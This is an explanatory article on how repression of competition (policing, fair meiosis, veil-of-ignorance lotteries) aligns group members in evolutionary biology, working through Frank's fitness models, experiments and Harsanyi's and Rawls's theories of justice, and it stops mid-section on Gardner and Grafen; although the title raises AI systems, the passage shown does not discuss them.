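# Repression of competition: how equal prospects align the members of a group, and whether this can work for AI systems

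## What is repression of competition, and what problem does it solve?

Repression of competition is any mechanism that stops the members of a group from gaining at one another's expense. Evolutionary biologists use the idea to explain how genes in a genome, cells in a body, insects in a colony and people in a society came to work together. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* counts policing, punishment, sanctions and the randomization of reproductive success as forms of repression. In this literature, policing means only repression that members of the group carry out at a cost to themselves. A chance process or a powerful outsider can also repress competition.

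A shared pasture illustrates the problem that all of them address. A herder who adds animals gets a larger share of the grass, while everyone bears the damage to the pasture. Each herder therefore has a reason to add animals, but when all of them do, the pasture yields less and they all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Garrett Hardin made this famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, describes the same tension in any population that lives in groups. An individual's success depends on both the share it wins from its neighbours and the group's total output, and winning a larger share tends to lower the total. This tension can arise without foresight or greed, because variants that take more from their neighbours will spread if they leave more copies, even when they harm the group.

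### The model without policing

Frank reduced the problem to a single line of algebra, which he first worked out for small groups of self-copying molecules inside primitive cells. Each individual has one trait, its competitiveness *z*, which is how much it invests in taking a larger share from its neighbours. The average of *z* over the whole group, the individual itself included, is *Z*. Fitness, *w*, means reproductive success: how many copies of its traits an individual passes on, compared with others in the population. The model sets it at

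w = (z/Z)(1 − Z)

The factor 1 − Z is the group's output per member. Resources the group uses for internal struggle can't be used for production, so output falls from 1 to 0 as Z rises from 0 to 1. The factor z/Z is the individual's share relative to an average member's, so someone exactly as competitive as the rest of the group has a share of 1.

Suppose four individuals all compete at level z = 0.1, which gives each a fitness of 0.9. If one of them raises its level to 0.5, the group average rises to 0.2 and output drops to 0.8. The deviant's share is 2.5 times the average, so its fitness is 2.0, while the fitness of the other three falls to 0.4. The more competitive trait therefore spreads. Once everybody has it, each individual's fitness is 0.5, down from 0.9 at the start.

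This escalation stops at an evolutionary equilibrium, a level z* at which no individual does better by deviating a little when nearly everyone else is at z*. Finding z* requires knowing how much a group's Z rises when an individual member's z rises. This quantity is relatedness, *r*, which *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank, 1996) defines as the slope of the group's trait on the individual's. With r = 0.25, an individual 0.1 above the population average is typically in a group 0.025 above it.

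Part of r comes from the individual's own membership in the group. An individual makes up 1/n of a group of n and contributes that share of the group average, so r is 1/n even when members are unrelated. Frank stresses this because readers often assume that random mixing means r = 0, which is false under this definition. The rest of r comes from resemblance between neighbours. Full siblings correlate at one half, so a group of four has r = 1/4 + (3/4)(1/2) = 0.625. In biology the resemblance usually comes from ancestry, but Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, points out that the mathematics is the same whatever the cause. Individuals may choose partners like themselves, or something outside the group may make its members behave alike.

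The equilibrium then follows by ordinary calculus, with r standing in for the slope of Z on z, a method that Taylor and Frank (1996), in *How to make a kin selection model*, set out in general form. Multiplying out the fitness expression gives

w = z/Z − z

Raising z changes w directly, and also indirectly by raising Z at the rate r:

dw/dz = ∂w/∂z + r(∂w/∂Z) = (1/Z − 1) − r(z/Z²)

At equilibrium everyone is alike, so z and Z both equal z*, and the slope is zero:

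(1/z* − 1) − r/z* = 0

Multiplying through by z* leaves 1 − z* − r = 0, and so

z* = 1 − r

*Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2024) calls a solution of this kind a candidate, since a zero slope can also mark a minimum. Here it is a maximum, because the second derivative at z* is −2r/(1 − r), which is negative for any r between 0 and 1. Selection also moves a population towards z* = 1 − r, because the slope is positive below that value, so more competitive variants spread, and negative above it, so they decline. Since everyone's share at equilibrium is 1, everyone's fitness is 1 − z*, which equals r.

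In the earlier group of four unrelated individuals, r = 0.25, so z* = 0.75 and fitness is 0.25. Competition within the group has used up three quarters of what the group could have produced. No member can raise its fitness by changing only its own competitiveness. If one member lowers its competitiveness to 0.5, its fitness falls to about 0.23 while its neighbours' fitness rises to about 0.34. If it raises its competitiveness to 1 instead, its fitness also falls to about 0.23. All four would have much higher fitness if they all competed less, but selection does not lead to that outcome. Equilibrium fitness is even lower in larger groups, at 0.01 for a hundred unrelated members.

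In a group of clones, r = 1. All members behave the same way, so z/Z is always 1 and fitness is 1 − z. Fitness is highest, at 1, when z = 0. Biologists call this outcome self-restraint, meaning low competitiveness that evolves without policing because the members of a group are related. It is explained by kin selection, the principle that natural selection can favour a trait that lowers its bearer's fitness if it raises the fitness of others who tend to carry the same trait.

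Frank shows in the 2024 article that r also equals the fraction of the total variation in competitiveness that lies between groups rather than within them. When groups differ greatly from one another but members of the same group hardly differ, competition between groups dominates and selection favors restraint. Biologists have argued for decades about whether to credit such outcomes to kin selection or group selection, but in this model the two explanations are equivalent.

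Experiments support the predicted direction. A fig wasp mother crawls into a fig, lays her eggs and dies, and her sons compete inside the fig for mates. So a mother's sons are her investment in competition, and her daughters are her contribution to the output that all the mothers share. When the model also counts her success through daughters, the best fraction of sons is (1 − r)/2, which is zero or nearly so for a lone mother, a quarter for two unrelated mothers and 37.5% for four. Frank controlled how many mothers entered each fig and found, as he recounts in the 2009 chapter, that the proportion of males rose with the number of mothers. The wasps were adjusting their behaviour to the number of mothers present, so the experiment shows the result of past selection but doesn't track the evolution itself.

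A bacterial experiment described in the same chapter did track it, but also showed that cooperation depends on a condition the simple formula omits. Some bacteria secrete a molecule that captures iron, which any neighbour can then use, even one that didn't help make the molecule. Griffin and colleagues varied how closely related the bacteria in each group were, and whether productive groups contributed more to the next generation or all groups contributed equally. Production of the shared molecule did best when relatedness was high and productive groups could outgrow others. Restraint benefits an individual only by making its group more productive, which doesn't help if the individual's success depends only on how it does relative to its own neighbours. If *s* is the probability that an individual's ultimate rivals are members of its own group, the level of cooperation, 1 − z*, becomes r(1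 − s)/(1 − rs). For four unrelated members, setting s at one half cuts cooperation from 0.25 to about 0.14, and with s = 1 it disappears. Equal contributions from every group had this effect in the experiment.

### Taking away the chance to gain

Kin selection favours strong self-restraint only when group members are closely related, but many cooperative groups are genetic mixtures, some of them by nature. The first cells, for example, must have brought together different kinds of replicating molecule, so kin selection alone cannot explain cooperation among those molecules. Reciprocity (helping those who have helped before), the other standard explanation, usually requires individuals to recognise one another and remember past interactions, which molecules cannot do.

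In the model, another way to reduce competition can be to remove the effect of z/Z, the factor that lets a competitive member enlarge its share. Suppose some mechanism gives every member an equal share whatever its competitiveness. The factor is then 1 for everybody, and fitness is 1 − Z. Raising z now only lowers the group's output, and the individual's own fitness falls at the rate r. The best level of competitiveness is zero for clones, siblings and complete strangers alike. Under these equalized prospects, every member has the same expected success whatever it does to its rivals, so it can do better only if the group does better.

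Among strangers in a large group, r is small, so each member still has only a weak incentive to promote the group's good. Repression of competition removes the much stronger incentive to act against it.

Fair meiosis is the classic case. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two in each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives both copies an even chance. A chromosome then cannot outcompete its partner, and can increase its own transmission only by being part of an organism that leaves more offspring. Some variants, however, end up in more than half of the eggs or sperm, which geneticists call meiotic drive. Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, notes that such a variant can spread through a population even while it raises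 the death rate. But chromosomes with such variants often carry harmful genes too, and any gene elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the drive escapes some of that harm. Selection therefore favours suppressors for their immediate advantage, and fairness is a by-product. Leigh compared the result to a "parliament of genes" that keeps small cabals from profiting at the expense of the whole.

### How the idea developed

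The idea is older than genetics, and Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, traces it to Adam Smith. In Leigh's summary, Smith argued that people with enough common interest in their group's good would combine to suppress those who acted against it. John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules before knowing what position they will hold, is a later, related idea. Frank finds in these philosophers the ideas that a cohesive group benefits its members and that randomizing positions leads to fairness, but he does not claim that they anticipated the biology in any detail.

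Leigh brought the idea into biology with papers on meiosis in 1971 and 1977. It went no further for a while because meiosis was the only convincing example, a weak basis for a general principle. Richard Alexander supplied a second in books of 1979 and 1987. He argued that human societies grew by restricting competition within them, because societies that did so won out over those that did not. Among other examples, he cited socially imposed monogamy, which evens out reproductive opportunity among young men. They are the people most likely to fight one another, and a society also relies on them to fight its enemies. Frank (2013), in *A new theory of cooperation*, recalls being "stunned" to find something truly new in a subject he had thought complete.

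In 1987, Leo Buss extended the idea to the cells of the body. A large animal has so many cells that mutation will produce rival lineages, and a lineage that got more than its share of places among the eggs or sperm would gain even if the animal suffered. Buss proposed that animals limit this by setting aside the reproductive cells early in development, after which the remaining lineages can gain only through the success of the whole animal. In 1988, John Maynard Smith agreed that the threat was real but disagreed about the remedy. He pointed out that an animal's cells hardly need restraining because they all descend from a single cell and are very nearly clones.

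In the model's terms, Maynard Smith was saying that r is close enough to 1 for self-restraint to suffice, and Buss that it is not. They therefore disagreed about how fast mutation makes cells differ, and their explanations are compatible in principle. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that biologists view self-restraint and enforcement as alternatives because high relatedness favours the first and low relatedness the second. Maynard Smith also concluded from the cases known by then that each time units of life have merged into a larger individual, something has had to suppress the disruptive effects of selection among the parts.

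Frank expressed that lesson mathematically. In an interview published by Reflections on Papers Past as *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), he says that before his 1995 paper, everyone who followed the subject knew that kin selection was insufficient for genetically mixed groups, but none of the many ideas about what might supplement it was general enough. His own answer, in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank 1995), was to add a second trait, investment in policing, to the model above. Eight years later he claimed that repression of competition is the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, alongside kin selection.

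How far to accept the ranking depends partly on how the forces are counted. The 2003 article grants that reciprocity is also a major force but sets it aside because few organisms have the mental abilities it requires and it often makes sense only between two parties. The 2009 chapter lists four forces: correlated behaviour, repression of competition, the value that an actor places on the welfare of others, and synergism, where partners with complementary abilities gain by working together. Genetic relatedness typically lies behind both the first and the third, so if those two are counted together, repression is one of three forces. The history is also Frank's own reconstruction, and he says that others may have reached the same ideas by a different path.

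The more serious reservation concerns how repression gets started. Even if a group would do better when nobody could cheat, natural selection may not produce a way to prevent cheating. As Frank himself points out, a member that contributes to such a mechanism is at a disadvantage beside neighbours that benefit without contributing. The 1994 model does not solve this problem because its members cannot change one another's competitiveness. The policing trait was meant to let them do so.

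## How does Frank's model turn the group's benefit into each member's interest?

In the model without policing, each member has a single trait, its competitiveness, and selection on that trait leaves groups of unrelated members far below what they could produce. In 1995 Frank added a second trait, the policing level *a*. This is how much a member invests in a mechanism that represses competition throughout its group, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (enough to repress competition completely if every member did the same). Each unit of investment costs the member *c*. The average policing level in the group, the member itself included, is *A*, and fitness becomes

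w = [A − ca + (1 − A)z/Z][1 − (1 − A)Z]

If nobody polices, a and A are both 0 and the expression reduces to the earlier one, (z/Z)(1 − Z). Policing changes both the member's share and the group's output.

The first bracket is the member's share of the group's resources. Policing removes a fraction A of those resources from competition, and the members divide it equally, so each gets A from it however competitive it is. They still compete for the remaining 1 − A, where a member's take is proportional to z/Z as before. The term −ca is what the member loses by policing, which depends only on its own investment, whereas A depends on everyone's.

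The last bracketed term is the output per member. Members' average competitiveness is Z, but policing lets them express only (1 − A)Z, and only the expressed part does damage. The damage Frank has in mind is either destroying a neighbour's offspring or resources, for example by eating its eggs, or overusing something the whole group lives on, as the herders do with their pasture.

In the earlier group of four unrelated individuals, each competes at z = 0.75 and has a fitness of 0.25. If c is 0.2 and one of them starts to police at a = 0.4, the group average A becomes 0.1 and output rises from 0.25 to 0.325. The three neighbours keep their full shares and have a fitness of 0.325 each. The policing member loses a fraction 0.08 of its share and has a fitness of 0.299. It does worse than its neighbours, but better than it did before and better than the members of all the other groups in the population,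 who still have a fitness of 0.25.

### When policing spreads

Frank applies the method that gave z* = 1 − r to each trait in turn. He assumes that the two traits vary independently and that mutations are small, so each trait can have its own gradient. When everyone in the population has the same a and z, each member's share is 1 − ca and the group's output is 1 − (1 − a)z.

A small rise in competitiveness increases the member's share at the rate (1 − a)(1 − r)/z and lowers output at the rate r(1 − a). Multiplying each by the other part of fitness and adding them gives

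dw/dz = (1 − a){[(1 − r)/z][1 − (1 − a)z] − r(1 − ca)}

A small rise in policing changes the share only by its cost. The group average A goes up by r times the member's own increase, so the member gets a little more from the equal division and a little less from the contested part, and these cancel because its competitiveness is average. Output rises at the rate rz, since the extra policing represses a further fraction r of a competitiveness of z. Therefore

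dw/da = rz(1 − ca) − c[1 − (1 − a)z]

The positive term is the member's return from living in a more productive group, and the negative term is what it gives up by policing. The expression includes no reward for a member that polices more than its neighbours do. The member's whole return comes through the group, so the group's benefit counts as its own interest only at the rate r.

Now start from a population that has never policed. Competitiveness is 1 − r, output is r, and a = 0, so the gradient is

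dw/da = r(1 − r) − cr = r(1 − r − c)

This is positive when r < 1 − c. A rare policing variant then spreads, and otherwise it disappears.

Competitiveness doesn't stay at 1 − r once policing begins. Setting dw/dz to zero gives the level at which it settles for any given amount of policing:

z = (1 − r)/{1 − a[1 − r(1 − c)]}

This rises with a. Substituting it into the policing gradient gives r(1 − c − r) multiplied by something that is always positive, so if policing can start, it keeps increasing until a = 1. Frank wrote in 1996 that policing increases towards 1 once it can invade at all.

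With c = 0.2 and r = 0.4, policing can invade because 0.4 is below 0.8. The table shows what happens as policing increases, assuming competitiveness has time to settle at each level.

| Policing level (a) | Competitiveness (z) | Competitiveness expressed, (1 − a)z | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
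| 1 | 1.88 | 0 | 0.80 |

Fitness doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, but half of full policing produces less than a quarter of that gain, because members respond by competing harder. If competitiveness had stayed at 0.6, that much policing would have halved the expressed part of it to 0.3, but the expressed part only falls to 0.45.

Frank later described policing as a way of imposing the correlation that kinship supplies in other groups. A group that polices at level a has an effective correlation of a + (1 − a)r, which is 0.7 in the middle row of the table. This description fits how members divide resources, but policed members are not equivalent to relatives. In a group whose real relatedness was 0.7, competitiveness would settle at 0.3, because relatives have less reason to compete. Policing doesn't reduce members' reason to compete and removes only part of their opportunity to do so.

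With r = 0.9 and the same cost, policing doesn't spread, because the gradient at the start is 0.9 × (−0.1), or −0.09. Self-restraint already holds competitiveness at 0.1 and gives a fitness of 0.9. Full policing would lower fitness to 0.8, because each member would give up 0.2 to prevent a loss of 0.1.

Fitness is r in a population that relies on self-restraint and 1 − c in a population that polices fully, so everyone would be better off with policing when r < 1 − c. In this model, that is also the condition under which selection on individuals favours policing. Selection does not generally favour what is best for the group, however. In the same model, competitiveness rises to 1 − r even though everyone loses by it.

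The agreement also fails for mutants that take a large step. Frank works out the fitness of a rare individual that invests any amount in policing while the rest of the population invests none. If it invests a = 1 at a cost of 0.2, its fitness is 0.8 × [1 − (1 − r)²], which exceeds r only when r is below 0.75. When r is between 0.75 and 0.8, policing can still invade by small steps, but a mutant that went straight to a = 1 would be less fit than the rest of the population.

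Frank concludes in his 1995 abstract that self-restraint is not sufficient and that mutual policing is "required for the evolution of increasing social complexity". His model supports a narrower claim, that policing can spread when relatedness is below 1 − c, provided members have some trait that lets them restrain one another at a loss of c to themselves. Above 1 − c, self-restraint is enough.

### Why low relatedness favours policing

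In Frank's model, policing spreads when group members are not close relatives. Many readers find this backwards, because policing is a costly contribution to a good that the whole group shares, and kin selection normally favours such contributions more among close relatives.

The puzzle disappears when competitiveness, z, is held fixed. The gradient at the start of policing is rz − c(1 − z), which increases with r, so relatedness helps policing, as one would expect from kin selection. If z is 0.6 and c is 0.2, for example, policing spreads only when r exceeds about 0.13. But relatedness also determines how competitive the population was before policing arrived. When r is low, z is close to 1 and the group produces very little, so policing can recover a lot of lost output. This indirect effect outweighs the direct one.

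In a group of a hundred unrelated members, policing can benefit the member that does it. Here r = 0.01, competitiveness is 0.99, and fitness is 0.01. If one member polices at a = 0.1, the group's average policing rises by only a thousandth. But repressing a thousandth of the struggle raises output from 0.01 to 0.01099, a gain of almost 10%, because output was so low to begin with. Policing takes 2% from that member, which still ends up about 8% better off. In a group with r = 0.9, the same level of policing raises output by 1% and also takes 2% from the member.

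The comparison depends on each member giving up a percentage for policing. In absolute terms, a member of the group of a hundred gives up 2% of almost nothing. The model thus assumes that policing takes the least from members where competition has done the most damage. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (El Mouden, West and Gardner, 2010) relaxes this assumption and finds that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

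Within Frank's assumptions, the result doesn't depend on his method. The models in *The evolution of competition and policing* follow the frequencies of individual alleles (variants of a gene) in families of full siblings (relatedness r = 1/2) and half siblings (r = 1/4). When there is no policing, an allele that slightly increases policing can spread only if the cost c is below 1/2 in the full-sibling families and below 3/4 in the half-sibling families. Both thresholds match the condition r < 1 − c.

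These genetic models also separate the two effects of relatedness. With competitiveness fixed, selection among families in favour of policing is about twice as strong for full siblings as for half siblings. Conditions become more favourable to policing among half siblings only when competitiveness can evolve. The article concludes that policing evolves by the same process as altruism towards kin, though it holds a group together by a different mechanism. Calling it an alternative to kin selection is therefore slightly misleading. A member that polices among strangers still gains only through the fraction r of the group's improvement that returns to it, and in a large group that fraction is mostly its own 1/n.

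### What happens to competitiveness under full policing

When a = 1, the factor 1 − a in front of the competitiveness gradient is zero, so dw/dz is zero for every value of z and there is no selection on competitiveness. A member ten times as competitive as its neighbours gets the same share as they do and does the group no harm.

When prospects were equal in the previous section, competing still damaged the group, so selection reduced competitiveness to zero. Frank's policing equalizes the shares and also prevents the damage. This is better for the group, but it removes the selection pressure on members to become less competitive.

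Competitiveness is also very high by the time policing is complete. Frank suggests thinking of a fraction a of each member's competitive investment as going toward avoiding the police. A member must then invest more to achieve the same effect, and in this version of the model the extra investment carries no penalty. As policing approaches 1, competitiveness approaches (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], which is 1.875 when r = 0.4 and c = 0.2. The genetic models give the same formula for the two kinds of family they cover. With the cost c still at 0.2, competitiveness reaches 1.25 among full siblings and 3.75 among half siblings.

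Without policing, a value above 1 would make output negative. Policing makes such a value possible because only the fraction that members manage to express reduces the group's output.

Competitiveness can then drift, because selection no longer pushes it either way. It can't drift down indefinitely without consequences, though, because policing is costly and has to keep paying for itself. At a = 1 the policing gradient is rz(1 − c) − c, and so members gain by keeping up their policing only while

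z ≥ c/[r(1 − c)]

With r = 0.4 and c = 0.2, this minimum is 0.625. Suppose competitiveness drifts below it, perhaps because less competitive families have done well by chance. Members who police slightly less then gain more than they lose, so policing starts to decline. With less policing, members have more to gain by competing, so selection raises competitiveness, and policing is soon favoured again. In this model, policing lasts only because members would compete strongly without it.

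The minimum competitiveness is higher where relatedness is lower. At r = 0.1 it is 2.5, so if policing suddenly ended, output would be 1 − 2.5, which is below zero, and the group would leave no descendants. A population at r = 0.1 that had never policed would have competitiveness of 0.9 and a fitness of 0.1, which is poor but survivable. At a cost of 0.2, the minimum exceeds 1 when r is below 0.25, so any group of five or more unrelated members that depends on full policing would collapse without it, unless its members had time to evolve lower competitiveness.

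The minimum is so high because each member has little influence over the total. In a group of ten unrelated members, a member that cuts its policing from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.02 and lowers the group's average policing by 0.01. If competitiveness were 1, output would fall by 0.01, and the member would gain overall. If it were 2.5, output would fall by 0.025, which is just enough to cancel the saving.

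Members of such a group invest in fairness while keeping a strong tendency to take more than a fair share. Frank calls this a duality, and has also called it a double standard, meaning that selection acts separately on the two traits. "Double standard" doesn't imply hypocrisy here, since the model applies equally to molecules. A member benefits from supporting a system that restrains everyone, because its group then produces more, but it also benefits from seeking an advantage wherever the system fails to prevent it. Selection favors both traits most strongly in the groups with the lowest relatedness.

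In Frank's model, the competitiveness of policed members can exceed 1, which seems to imply negative fitness. Frank answers this doubt by comparing the members to a fish that lives at great depth. The water outside balances the high pressure inside the fish, so it is in no danger there, but it explodes if brought to the surface. Likewise, a competitiveness above 1 implies negative fitness only in a population without policing. The comparison doesn't show that members of real groups become this competitive. That depends on whether competitiveness is really harmless to its bearer, which Frank himself thought unrealistic.

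### When competitiveness has a cost of its own

In the 1995 model a member can raise its competitiveness without limit and pay nothing, even when policing makes the whole investment useless. A real animal has to grow its weapons or spend energy on its fights, whether or not it wins anything by them. Frank added a cost *d* for each unit of competitiveness in his 1996 article, and the resulting model is the one that Frank presents in 2003, in an article that also covers ostracism and the domestication of microbes by their hosts:

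w = (1 − ca − dz)[A + (1 − A)z/Z][1 − (1 − A)Z]

The last bracket, output, is unchanged. The middle bracket is still the division of resources, but the reduction for policing has moved to a new factor at the front. That factor is the vigour the member has left after the reductions for both policing and competitiveness.

Moving the policing cost has a small effect of its own, even when d is zero. In the 1995 version the cost is a fixed deduction from the share, and in the newer version it reduces everything the member obtains by a fixed percentage, including what it wins from others. Policing still begins when r < 1 − c, but it may no longer go to completion. The 2009 chapter uses this version without d, and when both traits have the same relatedness its formula for the policing level is

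a* = 1/c − 1/(1 − r)

with a* kept between 0 and 1. At c = 0.2, policing is complete for any r up to 0.75. At r = 0.78 it stops at about 0.45, where the 1995 version would carry it to 1. In the running example policing is still complete, but competitiveness climbs only to 1.5 on the way instead of 1.875. Frank says in 1996 that the two versions have the same qualitative and quantitative consequences when d is zero. That is correct about where policing starts and close enough elsewhere if policing is cheap, but with c = 0.5 the newer version never reaches full policing at any relatedness.

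A positive d makes a much larger difference. Under full policing, the competitiveness gradient is then −d instead of zero, because competitiveness gives a member no advantage and still reduces its fitness. Selection therefore reduces competitiveness. As it falls, policing becomes less worthwhile, so members do less of it. Competitiveness then becomes advantageous again, and the population settles where the two tendencies balance. Frank solved the equations numerically over a range of costs and found that intermediate levels of both traits are common.

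For r = 0.4, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1, both gradients are zero at a policing level of about 0.79 and a competitiveness of about 0.56. Fitness there is about 0.69, compared with 0.40 if nobody policed. If policing stopped, the group's output would drop to about 0.44 before members had time to adjust. The group would survive this serious loss, but in the 1995 version, where competitiveness is 1.875, it would not survive the end of policing.

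Competitiveness therefore no longer simply rises as policing declines. When policing takes few resources and is nearly complete, competitiveness is low because members gain almost nothing from it. As policing takes more resources and declines, competitiveness at first rises because members have more opportunities to gain from it. Once policing is weak, competitiveness falls again because members need less of it to overcome the remaining repression. A higher d lowers competitiveness, and policing then declines as well because there is less to police.

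The cost of competitiveness doesn't always remove the danger that the fish illustrates. At r = 0.1, with the same two costs, policing settles at about 0.67 and competitiveness at about 1.46, so a sudden end to policing would still bring output below zero. The cost also makes the group worse off in the running example, where members end up with a fitness of 0.8 without it and 0.69 with it. It discourages competition, but it also removes part of the reason for policing, and the members then lose more to the remaining competition than they save on enforcement.

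## Does an equal chance of success lead members to choose what is best for the group?

Frank's policing equalizes shares by taking resources out of competition. A lottery over positions also equalizes prospects, and it can change whether members help one another. Suppose an act lowers the actor's payoff by 3 and raises another member's by 5. Someone who knows they will be the actor would lose 3, so they refuse. Someone with an even chance of either role expects ½(−3) + ½(5) = 1, so they expect to gain from a rule that requires the actor to perform the act.

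If an act takes 3 from the actor and gives 5 to the recipient, and chance picks both from a group of *n*, each member expects to gain 5/n − 3/n = 2/n. This is an equal share of the group's total gain of 2. If the actor lost 5 and the recipient gained only 3, each member would expect to lose 2/n and would reject the act. With equal chances, members accept exactly those acts that raise the group's total.

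A fair lottery over positions gives members equal prospects but can leave them with unequal shares. Suppose two members start with 10 each, and one (the actor) gives up 3 so that the other gains 5. The lottery leaves them with 7 and 15, whereas under equal shares they pool the 22 and take 11 each. The expected gain is 1 either way, but the lottery works only if members commit themselves before they know their roles, since whoever is drawn as the actor would then rather back out. Equal shares work even for a member who already knows they will be the actor, as long as the other member bears half the loss. If they share only the benefit, the actor would get back 2.5 for the 3 given up, and so would refuse.

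The lottery must also be impossible to bias. A member who could raise their chance of being the recipient to 3/4 would expect to gain 3 from the act, while the other member would expect to lose 1. The favoured member would expect to gain even from the wasteful act that costs 5 and gives 3, because ¾(3) − ¼(5) = 1.

### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's minimum

In papers of 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi turned this kind of reasoning into an account of justice. The philosopher Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, reconstructs it step by step. An impartial observer compares ways of arranging society, with a probability of 1/n of becoming each of its n members. When the observer imagines being a particular person, he adopts that person's preferences. He also obeys the standard theory of rational choice, which ranks gambles by expected utility,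 the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The value of an arrangement *x* is then

u(x) = (1/n)[u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)]

which is the average of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's last step is a moral one: society should choose as this observer would.

Rawls accepted the veil but rejected the rule of choosing the highest average. He argued that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities to positions and would not gamble with their basic prospects. They would therefore choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. In the example of two members who start with 10 each, helping raises the average from 10 to 11 but lowers the worst position from 10 to 7, so Harsanyi's observer would choose it and Rawls's chooser would not.

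A milder dislike of risk can have the same effect. Suppose each member starts with 4 and values any amount of resources at its square root. The act leaves the actor with 1 and the recipient with 9. The square roots of these amounts average 2, which is also the value of keeping 4. Anyone who starts with less than 4 refuses, although the average gain in resources is still 1.

Harsanyi could answer that utility already includes this dislike of risk, so such a person still maximizes expected utility. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that this makes the conclusion much weaker. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that represent a person's choices between lotteries, and other sets of numbers represent the same choices equally well. It takes further assumptions to conclude that these particular numbers measure how well off somebody is, or that one person's 5 is comparable with another's.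 Without those assumptions, Harsanyi has not shown that the average the observer maximizes is an average of welfare.

### Genes behind the veil

Okasha argues that Harsanyi's reasoning fits genes better than it fits people. His example is an allele, A, that biases meiosis in its own favor. Organisms with two copies of the ordinary allele, a, leave 10 successful gametes (eggs or sperm), those with one copy of each leave 9, of which 6 carry A, and those with two copies of A leave 8.

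A copy of a in an ordinary organism leaves 5 copies, while a rare copy of A leaves 6, so A spreads. Okasha reports that it settles at a frequency of about 45%, but that figure doesn't appear to account for two copies of an allele in one organism sharing its output. If p is the frequency of A and mating is random, a copy of A leaves 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p copies on average, and a copy of a leaves 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p. A leaves one more copy than a at every frequency, so it takes over completely, and every organism ends up leaving 8 gametes instead of 10. If meiosis were fair, each allele in a mixed organism would leave 4.5 copies, and A would disappear because it would leave half a copy fewer than a at every frequency.

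Okasha then puts this in Harsanyi's terms. He uses an allele's "preferences" as shorthand for what selection would favour if the allele could affect the outcome. Without fair meiosis, A does better in an organism that leaves two gametes, one of them carrying A, than in an organism that leaves three without A. With fair meiosis, an allele in a mixed organism that leaves N gametes is in N/2 of them on average, so only a larger N improves its prospects. Harsanyi's observer would rank the outcomes the same way. He has an even chance of being A or a, so if *k* of the N gametes carry A, the expected number carrying his allele is ½k + ½(N − k) = N/2.

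The objections of Sen and Weymark have little force for genes. Fitness is a count of copies, so one gene's success is directly comparable with another's. Selection also favors the gamble with the best average result, provided that the population is very large and each organism's luck is independent of the others'. The second condition fails when something like the weather affects all the organisms together. If each organism of a type leaves 1 or 3 offspring depending on its own coin toss, the type doubles every generation and is four times as numerous after two. If one toss decides for all of them, the type is only three times as numerous after one good generation and one bad one. Meiosis meets the second condition because the result in one organism doesn't affect the result in another.

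The two alleles in a mixed organism would still have equal prospects if a single coin toss decided which of them went into all its gametes. Okasha points out that this would align the alleles just as well, and says he doesn't know why a separate toss for each gamete evolved instead.

In practice, the harder condition to meet is that nobody can bias the lottery. Most known genes that bias it work in pairs. In fruit flies, one gene makes a toxin that destroys gametes lacking an antidote, and a nearby gene on the same chromosome supplies the antidote. The pair gains because the two genes are usually inherited together. When chromosomes exchange segments before the gametes form, they tend to separate the two genes, and the toxin is then as likely to destroy copies of its own gene as copies of the competing one. The biologist Mark Ridley saw this shuffling as the real counterpart of Rawls's veil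 of ignorance. Okasha replies that the veil hides which position one will hold, while the shuffling hides which partners one will have. He concludes that the shuffling helps keep the lottery fair but is not itself the lottery.

David Queller and Joan Strassmann apply the idea more widely in *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013). They distinguish ignorance of role or payoff from ignorance of relatedness, and list grouping and warning colours among the traits that ignorance can favour. Warning colours protect a group because predators learn to avoid them, but predators usually learn this by attacking some individual, and no member can know beforehand which one it will be.

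Ignorance of relatedness instead changes how much an animal values each relative. As WashU's *Ignorance is sometimes bliss* (2013) explains, the biologist William Hamilton expected organisms to become ever better at telling close kin from distant kin, because they could then direct their help to the closest. Suppose an animal shares a nest with a full sibling (relatedness ½) and a half sibling (¼). If it can tell them apart, it favours the full sibling. If it can't, it values each at the average, ⅜, and has no reason to favour either. This ignorance prevents favouritism, but the animal still knows its own role, so it doesn't have an even chance of being the one who benefits.

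Marshall, Johnstone and Thompson (2021), in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, tested the idea on mongooses that raise their young in communal litters. They gave extra food to half of the pregnant females in each group, which made the pups' birth weights more unequal. After the births, the fed mothers gave extra care to the pups of the unfed mothers rather than to their own. The smaller pups caught up, and pups from both sets of mothers were equally likely to survive to adulthood.

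Feeding the smallest pups looks like Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but maximizing the average, as Harsanyi proposed, can lead to it too. If a mother can't tell which pups are hers and a meal does more for a small pup than for a large one, she does best by feeding the small one. Equality then comes from diminishing returns, and a lottery among members whose needs differed less would not produce it.

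### When a group behaves like a single agent

Equal prospects give every member an interest in the group's success, but they do not guarantee that a population ever reaches what is best for the group. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) work out what equal prospects do guarantee. They treat each group as an agent that chooses among all the forms the group could take to maximize its expected reproductive success, and then check whether gene frequencies change as this predicts.

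Six links connect how well groups do with genetic change. If every group is already doing the best it can, no change in gene frequencies is expected, and no rare variant should be able to spread. If all groups fall short by the same amount, the frequencies of existing genes should again stay the same, but at least one possible variant should be able to spread. If groups differ in how well they do, genes should increase in frequency according to how strongly they are associated with success. If gene frequencies are not changing and no variant can spread, every group must be doing the best it can.

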